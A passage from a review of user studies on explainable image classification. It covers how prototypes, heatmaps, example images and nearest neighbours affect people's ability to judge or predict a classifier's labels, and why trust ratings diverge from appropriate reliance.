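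The workers judged 1,984 such comparisons, with pictures of birds, cars and animals. They chose ProtoPNet's matches as similar 40.41% of the time, and TesNet, the best of the seven methods, reached only 42.98%. The problem was the pairing, as the parts themselves were often clear. When the workers judged TesNet's prototypes without a match, they found 95.18% of them acceptable.

Training does not require a match to look convincing, because a classifier gives the right answer as long as the input is closer to the correct class's prototypes than to those of any other class, even if it is not very close to any of them. Davoodi and colleagues trained TesNet on seven groups of cats and dogs with one prototype per group. It was right about 88% of the time, although the matched regions had little in common.

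Newer methods may produce parts that are easier to recognise. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assigns each patch of a picture to exactly one of 1,024 learned part concepts. In a user study, 120 people saw examples of a concept and chose which of four regions in a new picture it corresponded to. They chose correctly 69% of the time, compared with 60% and 53% for two earlier methods and 25% for guessing. The marked parts were easier to understand than those from the earlier methods, but nobody in the study had to decide whether a label was right, and birds with matching wings can still belong to different species.

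### When marks are worth adding

Adding whole pictures and marking the matching parts seem to affect people's judgments differently. When Kim and colleagues added three pictures of the predicted species to a GradCAM heatmap, people accepted 83.2% of the correct bird labels, up from 72.4%, but rejected only slightly more of the wrong ones (36.8%, up from 32.8%). In the 2022 bird study, adding boxes to whole pictures made people reject more labels, both correct and wrong.

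Whether that extra caution pays depends on how often the classifier is right. CHM-Corr's boxes raised the rejection of wrong labels by 14.67 percentage points and lowered the acceptance of correct ones by 6.68. If the classifier is right with probability p, the boxes improve accuracy when

(1 − p) × 14.67 > p × 6.68

This holds when p is below about 0.69. CHM-Corr correctly classified 83.27% of the full set of test birds. At that rate, the same users would be 80.5% accurate with boxes and 83.7% without them, so boxes would lower their accuracy, although they raised it in the experiment.

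The boxes are more likely to help if people check only the labels the classifier is unsure about. Nguyen and colleagues calculated the combined accuracy if CHM-Corr decided alone whenever its confidence was at least 45% and users judged the remaining 13% of bird pictures. It was 86.25% with boxes and 84.91% without. Accepting the confident labels and rejecting all the others, with no human help, gave 85.48%.

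These figures probably exaggerate the benefit. They use answers from the experiment, where half the labels were wrong, and the published rates imply that nearly nine in ten of the low-confidence labels users judged were errors. In ordinary use, about six in ten would be. By the inequality above, boxes would still help at that error rate if users respond to uncertain labels much as they do to others. The same calculation on ImageNet, where users judged labels with a confidence below 50%, gave 87.89% with boxes and 88.05% without. Boxes are therefore most likely to improve on whole images alone when the classes are unfamiliar, the label is doubtful, and the user would otherwise say Yes too easily.

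## Predicting what the classifier will answer

A user who sees the label "flagpole" on a photograph of a barn can reject it by recognising the barn. Predicting that the classifier will answer "flagpole" is harder, because the user has to set aside what the photograph shows. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) showed people this photograph without the classifier's label and asked whether the classifier had answered "barn" or "flagpole".

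People who expect "barn" are assuming that the classifier sees what they see, a mistake the researchers call belief projection. People often predict each other the same way. Someone who recognises every picture and always projects will predict all of the classifier's correct answers and none of its errors. Participants in Alqaraawi and colleagues' study came close to this pattern, predicting most of the network's correct detections but fewer than half of its mistakes.

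### Choosing examples as a teacher would

Yang and colleagues tried to correct belief projection with Bayesian teaching, which treats an explanation as a lesson. The method uses a program to simulate the learner and searches for the training images most likely to lead that program to the classifier's answer.

Suppose the classifier has given the picture d* the answer y*. A candidate lesson E consists of four training images, two from the category y* and two from an alternative category. The probability of choosing that lesson is

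P(E | y*, d*) = L(y* | E, d*) / Σ L(y* | E′, d*)

Here L is the probability that the simulated learner, given only those four images, would choose y* for the picture. The sum runs over all candidate lessons E′, so a lesson is more likely to be chosen the better it leads the learner to the classifier's answer. L itself compares the two pairs of images:

L(y* | E, d*) = f(d* | E₁) / (f(d* | E₁) + f(d* | E₂))

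E₁ is the pair from the classifier's category, E₂ is the pair from the alternative, and f measures how well the picture fits a pair in the feature space. If the barn photograph scores 0.09 with two flagpole pictures and 0.01 with two barn pictures, L is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01), or 0.9. The researchers called a lesson helpful if L was above 0.8.

A high L can come from flagpole pictures that resemble the photograph or barn pictures that don't. When the classifier is wrong, the method therefore favours close matches from the wrong category and poor matches from the true one. That makes sense for teaching someone what the classifier will answer, but the same four images would be a bad guide to what the photograph shows.

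The researchers made heatmaps on the same principle. They covered parts of the picture with 1,000 random masks and averaged the masks, giving more weight to those that left the classifier confident in its answer. The pixels still visible in the average are the ones that lead to that answer.

### An experiment with 631 people

The researchers analysed the answers of 631 online participants, each of whom made 150 predictions without feedback. The classifier had labelled 50 of the pictures correctly and 100 incorrectly. For each mislabelled picture, participants chose between the classifier's label and the true category. For each correctly labelled picture, they chose between the true category and one that the classifier often confuses with it.

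The display had 15 versions, which differed in their category names, examples and heatmaps. The names were either real or generic ("Category A" and "Category B"). Participants saw helpful examples, random examples or none. They also saw either no heatmap, one that coloured the important pixels, or one that blurred the unimportant ones. Generic names always came with examples, because without them people could only have guessed. Results were similar for the two kinds of heatmap, so the researchers combined them.

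The main comparison was between 76 people who saw only the picture and the category names, and 66 who also saw helpful examples and heatmaps. The last two columns of the table show how two imaginary people would score if they recognised every picture.

| Share predicted correctly | No explanation | Full explanation | Always expects the truth | Always expects an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 49.83% | 55.04% | 33% | 67% |
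| Classifier right | 85.26% | 78.90% | 100% | 0% |
| Classifier wrong | 32.54% | 43.98% | 0% | 100% |

Without an explanation, people predicted the classifier's answers no better overall than chance. They were not guessing at random, though, since they predicted most of its correct answers and missed two thirds of its errors, as belief projection would lead us to expect. The full explanation helped people predict errors but made them somewhat worse at predicting correct answers. All three differences are statistically significant. Even with the explanation, people chose the true category for more than half of the errors.

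Much of the improvement seems to come from people being more ready to expect errors. Two measures, d′ and c, can be calculated from how often people chose the true category when the classifier was right and how often they did so when it was wrong. The explanation raised d′, the ability to tell the two situations apart, only from about 0.60 to 0.65. The bias towards choosing the true category weakened, with c moving from −0.75 to −0.48. These values are rough, partly because people can also miss the true category when they don't recognise the picture. The pattern resembles the effect of boxes in the 2022 bird study, where users rejected more labels without getting better at telling which were wrong.

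The overall gain also depends on how often the classifier is wrong. If it is right with probability p, the explanation improves predictions when

(1 − p) × 11.44 > p × 6.36

which holds when p is below about 0.64. With a classifier that is right 75% of the time, the same people would predict 72% of its answers without the explanation and 70% with it. Someone who simply named what was in each picture would score up to 75%.

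### Whether examples and heatmaps complement each other

Yang and colleagues conclude that examples help people confirm the classifier's correct answers in unfamiliar categories, while heatmaps help them spot its errors in familiar ones. Their results for heatmaps support this. Across all versions of the display, heatmaps raised people's odds of predicting an error by about half and cut their odds of predicting a correct answer by about 40%.

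The evidence for examples is weaker. Showing examples made no significant difference overall, whether the classifier was right or wrong. A benefit appeared only when the researchers compared helpful examples with random ones. Helpful examples roughly doubled the odds of predicting the classifier's answer when it was right, but had no significant effect when it was wrong. However, the researchers had spread the random examples evenly over the whole range of L, so about half of them pointed towards the option that the classifier had not chosen. Part of the advantage of helpful examples therefore comes from avoiding the harm done by misleading ones.

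The effect of examples also depended on how familiar the categories were, which was measured by having seven raters mark the pairs they could tell apart. The more familiar the pair, the better participants predicted correct answers and the worse they predicted errors. Examples weakened both tendencies. When the classifier was right, they improved predictions for unfamiliar categories, such as two similar breeds of terrier, but made predictions worse for familiar ones. When it was wrong, they helped with familiar categories and made predictions worse for unfamiliar ones. With familiar categories, examples therefore made people more likely to expect a mistake, as heatmaps did.

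A second experiment from the same group is a harder test of the claim. *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021) used unaltered photographs that a classifier confidently mislabels although people recognise them easily. The full set of 89 pictures also included ordinary errors and pictures the classifier labelled correctly. The 160 participants, in four groups of 40, saw no explanation, heatmaps, four examples chosen by Bayesian teaching, or both heatmaps and examples. The table gives percentages for a typical participant and category, calculated from the published statistical model.

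| Explanation | Classifier right | Ordinary error | Natural adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 27% | 26% |
| Examples | 88% | 32% | 35% |
| Heatmaps | 95% | 44% | 49% |
| Both | 88% | 39% | 47% |

Here the examples helped people predict the classifier's errors but hurt their predictions most when the classifier was right, which is the opposite of the role proposed for examples in the earlier paper. People with both explanations did slightly worse than people with heatmaps alone in every column. If the two kinds of explanation were complementary, combining them should have kept the strengths of each.

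The choice of categories may account for the difference. People without explanations predicted 97% of the classifier's correct answers in this experiment, compared with 85% in the earlier one, which deliberately included categories that the classifier tended to get wrong. If most of the categories were familiar, people had little to learn from the examples and could only be led to doubt answers they would have predicted correctly. The claim may therefore still hold for unfamiliar categories, but it has little support as a general reason to show examples and heatmaps together.

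Folke and colleagues say that heatmaps helped about four times as much as examples on adversarial pictures, but their coefficients imply a little over twice as much. They suggest that heatmaps work by showing the classifier attending to strange features.

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, turned this idea into a formula. People start with their own guess about the classifier's answer, then ask how closely the heatmap resembles the one they would have drawn to justify each option:

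P(answer | heatmap) ∝ P(answer) × exp(−λ(1 − similarity))

The constant λ controls how quickly an explanation's support for an answer falls as the explanation becomes less similar to what the person would have drawn for that answer. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that the classifier answered "toaster" and a 20% chance that it answered "quill". They then see a heatmap with a similarity of 0.2 to what they would mark for a toaster and 0.7 to what they would mark for a quill. With λ = 4, the heatmap multiplies the odds of "quill" by e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability from 20% to about 65%.

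To test the theory, the researchers asked one group of people to predict answers without heatmaps, another to predict them with heatmaps, and a third to outline the regions that mattered for each label. The formula's predictions for individual pictures correlated strongly (0.86) with the answers of people who saw heatmaps. The formula covers only heatmaps, but for training images, Yang and colleagues had already compared L with people's answers in the experiment with 631 participants. People predicted the classifier's correct answers better when L was higher, but L had no detectable relation to how well they predicted its errors.

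### Explanations that give the answer away

The software built both the helpful examples and the heatmaps in these experiments from the answer that participants were trying to guess, which weakens them as a test of understanding. Someone could often guess correctly by picking whichever pair of examples looked more like the picture, without learning anything about how the classifier works.

The problem is clearest in Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), *Explainable AI for medical imaging*. Seven radiology residents and a medical student predicted whether a network would find pneumothorax, air trapped around a lung, in eight chest X-rays. Before each prediction, they saw four examples, one of each kind of right and wrong diagnosis, and then the X-ray with its heatmap. On average they predicted six of the eight answers correctly. Someone who diagnosed every X-ray correctly and expected the network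 to agree would have predicted only four. But the heatmap showed the network's pixel-by-pixel estimate of where there was pneumothorax, and the network's answer follows from those estimates, so participants could have worked out much of the answer from the map's brightness. The study also had no comparison group that made predictions without explanations.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) avoided this by hiding the explanations during the test. In each of three sessions, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Some also saw heatmaps while studying. About 240 people took part in each of three experiments. The table shows how accurate their predictions were in the last session.

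| Classifier's task | Pictures and answers only | With GradCAM | With SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62.9% | 84.1% | 78.0% |
| Two families of leaves | 78.6% | 82.4% | 86.3% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 58.8% | 54.1% | 61.4% |

The first classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, and a heatmap makes this easy to see. SmoothGrad, which averages the heatmaps of many slightly altered copies of a picture, also helped with the leaves. None of the six heatmap methods tested helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps were less useful when the marked regions of the two classes looked alike. For example, a heatmap that marks a fox's ears doesn't show which ear shape the classifier associates with each kind of fox.

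The group without heatmaps learned from example pictures labelled with the classifier's answers, so the experiments measure what heatmaps add to examples. The examples were not chosen for their similarity to the test pictures. This group's accuracy rose from 70.1% to 78.6% with the leaves and from 55.7% to 62.9% with the huskies and wolves, but didn't change with the foxes. Practice may account for some of the improvement.

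Explanations do not always help people more than plain images shown with the classifier's answers. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked 240 people to work out which attributes of artificial images influenced a classifier. People who only compared images and predictions did better than those who saw concept-based explanations, and about as well as those who saw counterfactuals, which are images altered to change the classifier's answer. However, people identified some attributes more accurately with counterfactuals.

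Even an explanation that contains the answer may not help if people don't know how to read it. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) asked people with machine-learning experience whether blurring part of a picture would change the answer of a classifier that looked for trains and buses. One group saw artificial heatmaps that followed simple rules and nearly always indicated the correct response. They scored 68.1%, compared with 56.9% without an explanation, but the difference was not significant. The published percentages fit groups of only five to seven people, so the study could easily have been too small to detect a real benefit. Most people without heatmaps noticed that blurring didn't change the answer when the classifier had found neither a train nor a bus, but few of those with ordinary heatmaps mentioned this.

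### Showing the classifier's nearest neighbours

Similar images need not reveal the classifier's label if the software ignores that label and picks them by distance alone. In *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) tested such images on 149 people. The classifier sorted photographs into baseball and not baseball, and most of the non-baseball photographs showed other sports. Over three blocks of 20 pictures, participants labelled each picture themselves, predicted the classifier's label and then learned what the classifier had answered. From the second block on, the design called for showing the four nearest neighbours below each picture in half of the conditions.

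The researchers found the neighbours by reducing each picture's 4,096 features to a position on a two-dimensional map and measuring distances there. The classifier was right on 14 pictures in every block, so someone who recognised every picture and always expected the classifier to be right would score 14.

| Correct predictions out of 20 | First block | Second block | Third block |
|---|---|---|---|
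| Picture only | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Neighbours from the second block on | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |

The group with neighbours had an advantage of 1.5 pictures in the last block (p < 0.0001), but it barely beat the simple strategy. People did better when more of the neighbours matched the classifier's answer. The researchers deliberately chose pictures whose neighbours often belonged to the other class, so neighbours might be a better guide to the classifier's answers on ordinary pictures. The paper doesn't give separate scores for the classifier's correct answers and its errors, so we can't tell whether people overcame belief projection.

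Seeing the neighbours also affected people's own labels for the pictures. Participants who weren't shown neighbours were right about 98% of the time throughout. Those who were shown them went from 98.9% in the first block to 92.4% in the second and 93.4% in the third. Some may have confused labelling the picture with predicting the classifier's answer, but the researchers suggest that people had begun to see the pictures more as the classifier did. If so, an explanation can help people predict the classifier's answer but make them worse at judging whether it is right.

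### Fitting the examples to the user

Bayesian teaching uses the same simulated learner for everyone. Rong, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *I-CEE*, proposed choosing examples to suit what a particular user knows. Their software breaks the classifier's features into concepts and estimates, from labels that the user has given, how much the user relies on each. It then looks for training images with a large value of

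g(y | x) − g(y | x, e)

where g is the simulated user's confidence in the classifier's answer y, first for the whole image x and then for the image with its heatmap e applied. A large drop means that the parts the classifier relied on do not convince this user. The idea comes from research on learning, which has found that people learn most from corrections to mistakes they were confident about.

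In the user study, 100 people predicted a classifier's answers for pictures of German road signs and four kinds of auklet, a seabird. Half saw 20 examples with heatmaps chosen by I-CEE, and half saw 20 chosen by a version of Bayesian teaching. Each set stayed the same for all 15 test pictures, so the software could not tailor the examples to each answer.

With road signs, the I-CEE group's accuracy was 11.5% higher than the other group's (p = 0.007). With birds, the two groups did not differ significantly overall. On the six birds that the classifier got wrong, the I-CEE group correctly predicted the classifier's answer 46.3% of the time, and the other group 40.3%. With about 300 answers in each group, that gap could well be due to chance.

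Rong and colleagues designed the examples for one imaginary user who could distinguish only two groups among the four classes, then gave participants a warm-up task meant to make them think like that user. The study therefore did not test examples fitted to each participant's own knowledge. They also changed Bayesian teaching by leaving out the examples from the alternative category, and the examples it chose for road signs illustrated only two of the four classes. The result shows that the choice of examples can matter, but provides little evidence about whether tailoring them to each person works.

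### When agreement with the classifier is a mistake

A high simulatability score can also mean that an explanation has misled people. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) reports a pilot study with 33 people and four bird classifiers, each with its own kind of explanation. Participants saw explanations for four possible species and picked the one they thought was the bird's true species. The researchers defined simulatability as how often this choice matched the classifier's answer, although they had not asked participants to predict that answer.

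Their own classifier, which shows parts of the bird beside matching parts from a training image, scored highest, at 51.5%, compared with 38.4% for GradCAM. The published figures imply that when their classifier was wrong, people picked its wrong answer about 46% of the time and the true species 30% of the time. With GradCAM, the figures were about 28% and 32%. The groups of answers are small, and each method explained a different classifier. But these participants were trying to identify the true species, so choosing the classifier's wrong answer counted towards simulatability even though it was over-reliance.

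## Trust ratings and appropriate trust

People sometimes follow a classifier they say they distrust or overrule one they say they trust, so researchers distinguish stated trust, which people report on a rating scale, from reliance, which is how much they follow the classifier's answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on the advice appropriately, which means following it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

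Whether extra trust helps depends on how accurate the classifier is. Suppose an explanation makes people ten percentage points more likely to accept any label, right or wrong, without making them better at spotting errors. Their accuracy in judging labels rises by eight points if the classifier is right 90% of the time, and falls by two points if it is right 40% of the time.

### Separating influence from agreement

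Reliance can be hard to measure too. If a person and a classifier both mistake a bee-eater for a lorikeet, the person accepts a wrong label, but the classifier may not have influenced them. Many experiments therefore ask for one answer before showing the advice and another afterwards. Casolin and colleagues did this in their bird experiment and asked people to rate their confidence each time. Confidence rose by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale in every group, although people who saw examples gave up more of their right answers. When they were right and the classifier was wrong, people who saw heatmaps laid over the similar images kept their own answer only 72.7% of the time, the lowest share of any group. The researchers made little other use of ratings, which they consider unreliable, partly because participants may give the answers they think are expected.

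### Opinions of a sketch recogniser after it fails

*The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) studied what 1,150 users of QuickDraw thought of its classifier. QuickDraw is a website where people sketch an object and a neural network tries to recognise it. When the network failed, some users saw normative examples, which are typical drawings of the object they had meant to draw. Others saw comparative examples, which are similar drawings from other classes.

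Users who saw normative examples felt that they understood the system better and thought it more capable. Comparative examples did not always improve users' opinion of it. The researchers suggest that these examples sometimes exposed the system's limitations and surprised people.

Suppose a user draws a bicycle and the network fails to recognise it. If the user is shown typical bicycles from the training set, they may notice that their drawing lacks pedals and blame the drawing. If they are instead shown spectacles and handcuffs that the network treats as similar to the drawing, they may conclude that the network responds to two joined circles and misses what makes the drawing a bicycle. They then think less of the network but have learned something true about it.

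A lower rating can therefore be more accurate. To know whether either kind of example improved trust calibration, we would have to compare people's opinions with the network's real ability. The QuickDraw users also had no label to check, since they knew what they had drawn. In the bird study by Nguyen and colleagues, examples from several species helped people reject wrong labels, so a designer who chose examples by ratings alone might discard the more useful kind.

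In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) found a similar conflict with visual explanations of biased models. Better comprehension was associated with lower trust, which is a reasonable response to a biased model.

### How the leaf study scored appropriate trust

*How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) measured both decisions and ratings. (The lead author, Fumeng Yang, is not the Yang of the Bayesian teaching experiments.) The participants were 33 staff members of a US research laboratory, who spent about three hours on the task in person over two days. They played assistant botanists and decided whether to follow a classifier's suggestions about the species of a leaf.

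The classifier distinguished ten species using 14 measurements of each leaf, such as its elongation, and was right 71% of the time. The explanations showed training leaves in one of two forms. One was a greyscale photograph, and the other was a rose chart, a circular chart of the 14 measurements. The leaves appeared in one of three layouts:

- The grid had one column for each species, with the leaves most like the input at the top.
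- The tree started from the input and branched through leaves of the predicted species to leaves of other species.
- The graph placed the leaves in a network and drew further links between similar ones.

All three layouts showed the same leaves. The software searched for examples near the boundaries between species, so people could compare the predicted species with neighbouring ones. Every participant used all six displays and also judged photographs and rose charts without examples.

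In each condition, participants judged 27 suggestions, of which 20 were right. The researchers sorted the decisions as follows:

| Participant's decision | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it | Appropriate trust | Overtrust |
| Did not follow it | Undertrust | Appropriate trust |

Each score is a share of all 27 decisions, so "appropriate trust" is the same as accuracy in an accept-or-reject task. Someone who followed every suggestion would score 74% for appropriate trust and 26% for overtrust. Someone who followed three of the seven wrong suggestions would score 11% for overtrust, despite accepting 43% of them. The overtrust scores therefore look much lower than the over-reliance rates in other studies, which are shares of the wrong suggestions alone.

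### Which displays helped people judge the leaves

The table lists example effects that Yang and colleagues quote from each comparison. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Comparison | Measure | Cohen's d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples against none | Appropriate trust | 0.84 | 0.58 to 1.11 |
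| Examples against none | Overtrust | −1.01 | −1.66 to −0.42 |
| Photographs as examples against none | Undertrust | −0.41 | −0.58 to −0.22 |
| Photographs against rose charts | Appropriate trust | 1.90 | 1.60 to 2.20 |
| Photographs against rose charts | Overtrust | −1.63 | −1.88 to −1.40 |
| Photographs against rose charts | Undertrust | −1.13 | −1.33 to −0.90 |
| Photographs against rose charts | Rated helpfulness | 0.64 | 0.40 to 0.84 |
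| Layouts, with photographs | Trust scores | 0.09 | −0.28 to 0.45 |
| Tree against grid, with photographs | Rated helpfulness | −0.34 | −0.68 to 0.07 |
| Graph against tree, with photographs | Rated helpfulness | −0.62 | −0.96 to −0.22 |
| Layouts, with rose charts | Confidence in own decision | −0.08 | −0.42 to 0.28 |

When the examples were photographs, people made good decisions almost all the time with every layout, but they rated the graph less helpful than the others. One participant complained of having to "jump all over the map" to compare leaves. A designer who relied on helpfulness ratings would reject the graph, even though people made about equally good decisions with it.

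Rose charts produced a more worrying mismatch. Most people preferred the grid and found it easiest to understand, but their trust was more appropriate with the tree. Their confidence was about the same with every layout. The researchers single out the grid of rose charts for both overtrust and undertrust. Even so, their comparisons suggest that every display reduced overtrust compared with showing no examples, so the grid seems to have left some unwarranted trust in place rather than created it.

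A faithful explanation may not be the most useful one. The rose charts displayed the measurements that the classifier used, while the photographs included details it never received. People still did much better with photographs, probably because they could compare the leaves for themselves. Part of the gap may have nothing to do with the examples, because people in the rose-chart sessions saw only charts, never the leaf itself.

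These results are much better than those of the bird studies, in which people accepted many wrong labels. One likely reason is that people could see leaves of neighbouring species. Another is that they learned after every decision whether the classifier had been right and whether they had decided well. They also knew from the start that the classifier would be right about 70–90% of the time. Few people who use a classifier get this much help in judging how far to trust it.

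The researchers also gave participants a "trust meter", a slider from −100 to +100 that they could move at any time. Before learning the answer, people who saw photographs as examples tended to lower it for wrong suggestions, while people who saw rose charts hardly moved it. Once people learned whether the classifier had been right, they moved the meter a lot. Their stated trust depended heavily on whether they saw the classifier succeed or fail, just as trust fell in the MNIST experiments when errors became more common. Without feedback, people have no reason to lower their trust after an error they don't notice.

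### Ratings and decisions in the food experiment

Buçinca and colleagues directly tested whether ratings and prediction tasks indicate how well people will make decisions with an AI's help. In their food experiment, 183 people predicted the simulated AI's answers, and 65 others made their own decisions with its advice and explanations. Each person in both groups saw similar plates for half of the questions and ingredient lists for the other half.

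| Task and measure | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction: AI's answer predicted correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Prediction: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Prediction: preferred this version | 62% | 38% |
| Decision: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Decision: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Decision: preferred this version | 37% | 63% |

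The 15-point advantage of similar plates when the AI was wrong is statistically significant (p = 0.01). The prediction task alone would not have revealed it, because people's accuracy on that task was the same with both explanations. Calculated from the group averages, d′ was about 1.1 with similar plates and 0.8 with ingredient lists, so the plates seem to have helped people tell right advice from wrong. Repeating both experiments gave the same main results.

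Compared with 19 people who saw only the AI's advice, people who also saw an explanation of either kind had higher average trust (3.56 versus 3.17) and higher accuracy (74% versus 68%). Ranking the conditions by trust would therefore correctly place some explanation above none, but it would put the two kinds of explanation in the wrong order. The AI was right 75% of the time, so people with explanations still did no better than if they had always followed its advice.

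The researchers think effort explains why the tasks gave conflicting results. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, and those in the prediction task found the ingredient lists more demanding. People making their own decisions can skip a demanding explanation and follow the AI's advice. They may even take the explanation's complexity as a sign that the AI is competent.

A smaller study supports the idea that attention matters. Eleven people made the same kind of decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred similar plates, as most people in the prediction task had. But its findings on errors differed from the main experiment's. Many participants said that similar plates made errors easier to see, yet they agreed with wrong advice more often when they saw these plates. Some did not notice that the main picture differed from the examples, and others thought it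 was similar enough.

The researchers simulated the AI and its mistakes in the food task, so it was not a standard test of an image classifier. In one case, the simulated AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the examples made the error visible. A real search within the wrong class would pick the fries closest to the churros by the network's measure of similarity, which could make the mistake harder to notice. The experiment is therefore better evidence that ratings can mislead than that similar images expose a real network's errors.

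### Other evidence on ratings and reliance

Participants also rated the less effective explanation more favourably in Chen, Liao and colleagues' *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), which tested 26 people on text and tabular data. According to Casolin and colleagues' summary, participants often said that explanations highlighting features were easier to use, although they were more accurate with examples.

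In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), users of a bird identification app preferred explanations that drew boxes around parts of the bird and matched them to prototypes. They found whole example images intuitive but uninformative. But the part explanations that Kim and colleagues tested in *HIVE* led people to accept more than half of the wrong labels. The two studies used different displays and participants, so they do not show that anyone liked an explanation that misled them.

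In Casolin and colleagues' experiment, too, the kind of examples that led people to give fewer right answers made the AI easier to predict. In the second part, people predicted the AI's answers from explanations alone. When the AI was wrong and the examples matched its answer, people with examples predicted that answer about 34 percentage points more often than people with heatmaps, though this result comes from a single picture.

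Recent work gives little reason to expect that examples alone will calibrate trust. Raees and Papangelis cite three studies and list example-based explanations among the interventions that had no effect on appropriate reliance. In Ford and Keane's 2025 experiment, better-chosen examples helped people detect errors faster without raising their trust. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measured trust through reliance because of doubts about rating scales. Of the counterfactual explanations it tested, only those that gave ranges of values significantly increased reliance, and greater reliance could include following more wrong answers.

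*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) rejects the assumption that explanations calibrate trust, arguing that people can take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. It recommends making users check the advice, for example by asking them why it might be wrong. Raees and Papangelis also report benefits from measures that make people think before accepting advice. One such measure is having people answer before they see the AI's suggestion. Casolin and colleagues' participants did this for every bird, but examples still misled some of them.

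## Novices, unfamiliar categories and clinicians

Someone who knows terns well can reject an incorrect "Caspian tern" label without seeing examples, but a person who has never looked closely at a tern may study five photographs and still not see what sets the species apart. Examples therefore help people catch an error only if they don't already know the category but can see from the pictures that the input doesn't belong to it.

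If a user rejects a wrong label from memory with probability k, and a user who can't do that recognizes the error from the examples with probability s, then the examples raise the probability of catching the error by (1 − k) × s. To use invented numbers, k might be 0.95 and s 0.9 for handwritten digits, a gain of 4.5 percentage points. For similar species of tern, k might be 0.05 and s 0.1, a gain of 9.5 points. In an intermediate case, with k at 0.3 and s at 0.6, the gain would be 42 points. The formula leaves out the harm that examples do when they persuade people who would otherwise have doubted the label. But it shows why the same kind of explanation can look useful in one experiment and not in another.

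### Familiar and unfamiliar digits

In 2022, Ford and Keane tested the two ends of this range on the same people. Their 96 participants, all native English speakers, judged a network's labels for ordinary handwritten digits from MNIST and for digits in the Kannada script. Each person saw 21 digits of each kind, nine of which (43%) had wrong labels. Every label came with three training images chosen by a twin system. Before each half of the study, participants saw an average image of every digit with its name, so they had some preparation for judging the Kannada digits.

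The researchers matched the two sets with a computer measure of how much images differ, and the network was about 96% accurate on both scripts. The table shows the participants' average ratings and times.

| Measure | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels recognised as correct | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong labels recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Rated correctness of correct labels (1 to 5) | 4.80 | 4.26 |
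| Rated correctness of wrong labels (1 to 5) | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Time per correct label | 11.5 s | 13.3 s |
| Time per wrong label | 15.4 s | 15.4 s |
| Helpfulness of examples for correct labels (1 to 5) | 4.77 | 4.37 |
| Helpfulness of examples for wrong labels (1 to 5) | 3.49 | 3.71 |

The first two rows count a rating of 4 or 5 as "correct" and a rating of 1 or 2 as "wrong". For correct labels, the published totals imply that the researchers left out ratings of 3. If they also did this for wrong labels, people rated mislabelled Kannada digits as correct 57% of the time. Under that assumption, d′, which measures how well people tell right labels from wrong ones, falls from about 3.4 with familiar digits to 1.1 with Kannada digits. The 3.4 is very rough because people recognised nearly all the correct labels.

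People spent as long on wrong Kannada labels as on wrong labels in the familiar script, but caught far fewer of the Kannada errors. In both scripts, they found the examples more helpful for correct labels than for wrong ones. Ford and Keane suggest that people call an explanation helpful when the task feels easy. Ratings of trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the scripts. Participants did not learn which labels were wrong, so they could not know how many Kannada errors they had missed.

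Everyone saw examples for every label, so the experiment measures the effect of familiarity, not the benefit of examples. Ford and Keane conclude that examples help people judge correct labels in an unfamiliar domain but not wrong ones. Their design can't support either claim, because people might have recognised 90% of the correct Kannada labels, or 43% of the wrong ones, without any examples. The study also had no readers of Kannada. If such readers had also missed many of the errors, part of the difference would come from the digits themselves and not from the participants' lack of knowledge.

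The result still shows how hard it is for novices to use similar examples. A person who reads English knows that a 2 may have a loop at the bottom and that an 8 must have a closed loop at the top. A newcomer to Kannada can't learn which variations matter from seeing three similar digits. Ford and Keane later switched to typical examples to try to supply some of that knowledge.

### Examples that look similar to people

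Novices have another difficulty if the images a network treats as similar don't look similar to them. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, trained networks to match human judgements of similarity more closely. They first showed online workers a reference image and two others, and asked which of the two looked more like the reference. They collected 4,000 such judgements for photographs of butterflies and moths, and 2,000 for chest X-rays with and without pneumonia.

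The network then learned from the class labels and the judgements at once. For one label and one judgement, it tries to reduce

loss = λ × (classification loss) + (1 − λ) × max(d(r, a) − d(r, b) + 1, 0)

Here r is the reference image, a is the image the worker found more similar to it, b is the other image, and d is the distance in feature space. If a is at distance 3 from r and b is at distance 2, the second part is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, and training moves a closer to r and b farther away. Once a is at distance 1 and b is at distance 4, the second part is zero and no longer changes the network. The researchers set λ to 0.5, which gives equal weight to labelling the images correctly and matching people's similarity judgements.

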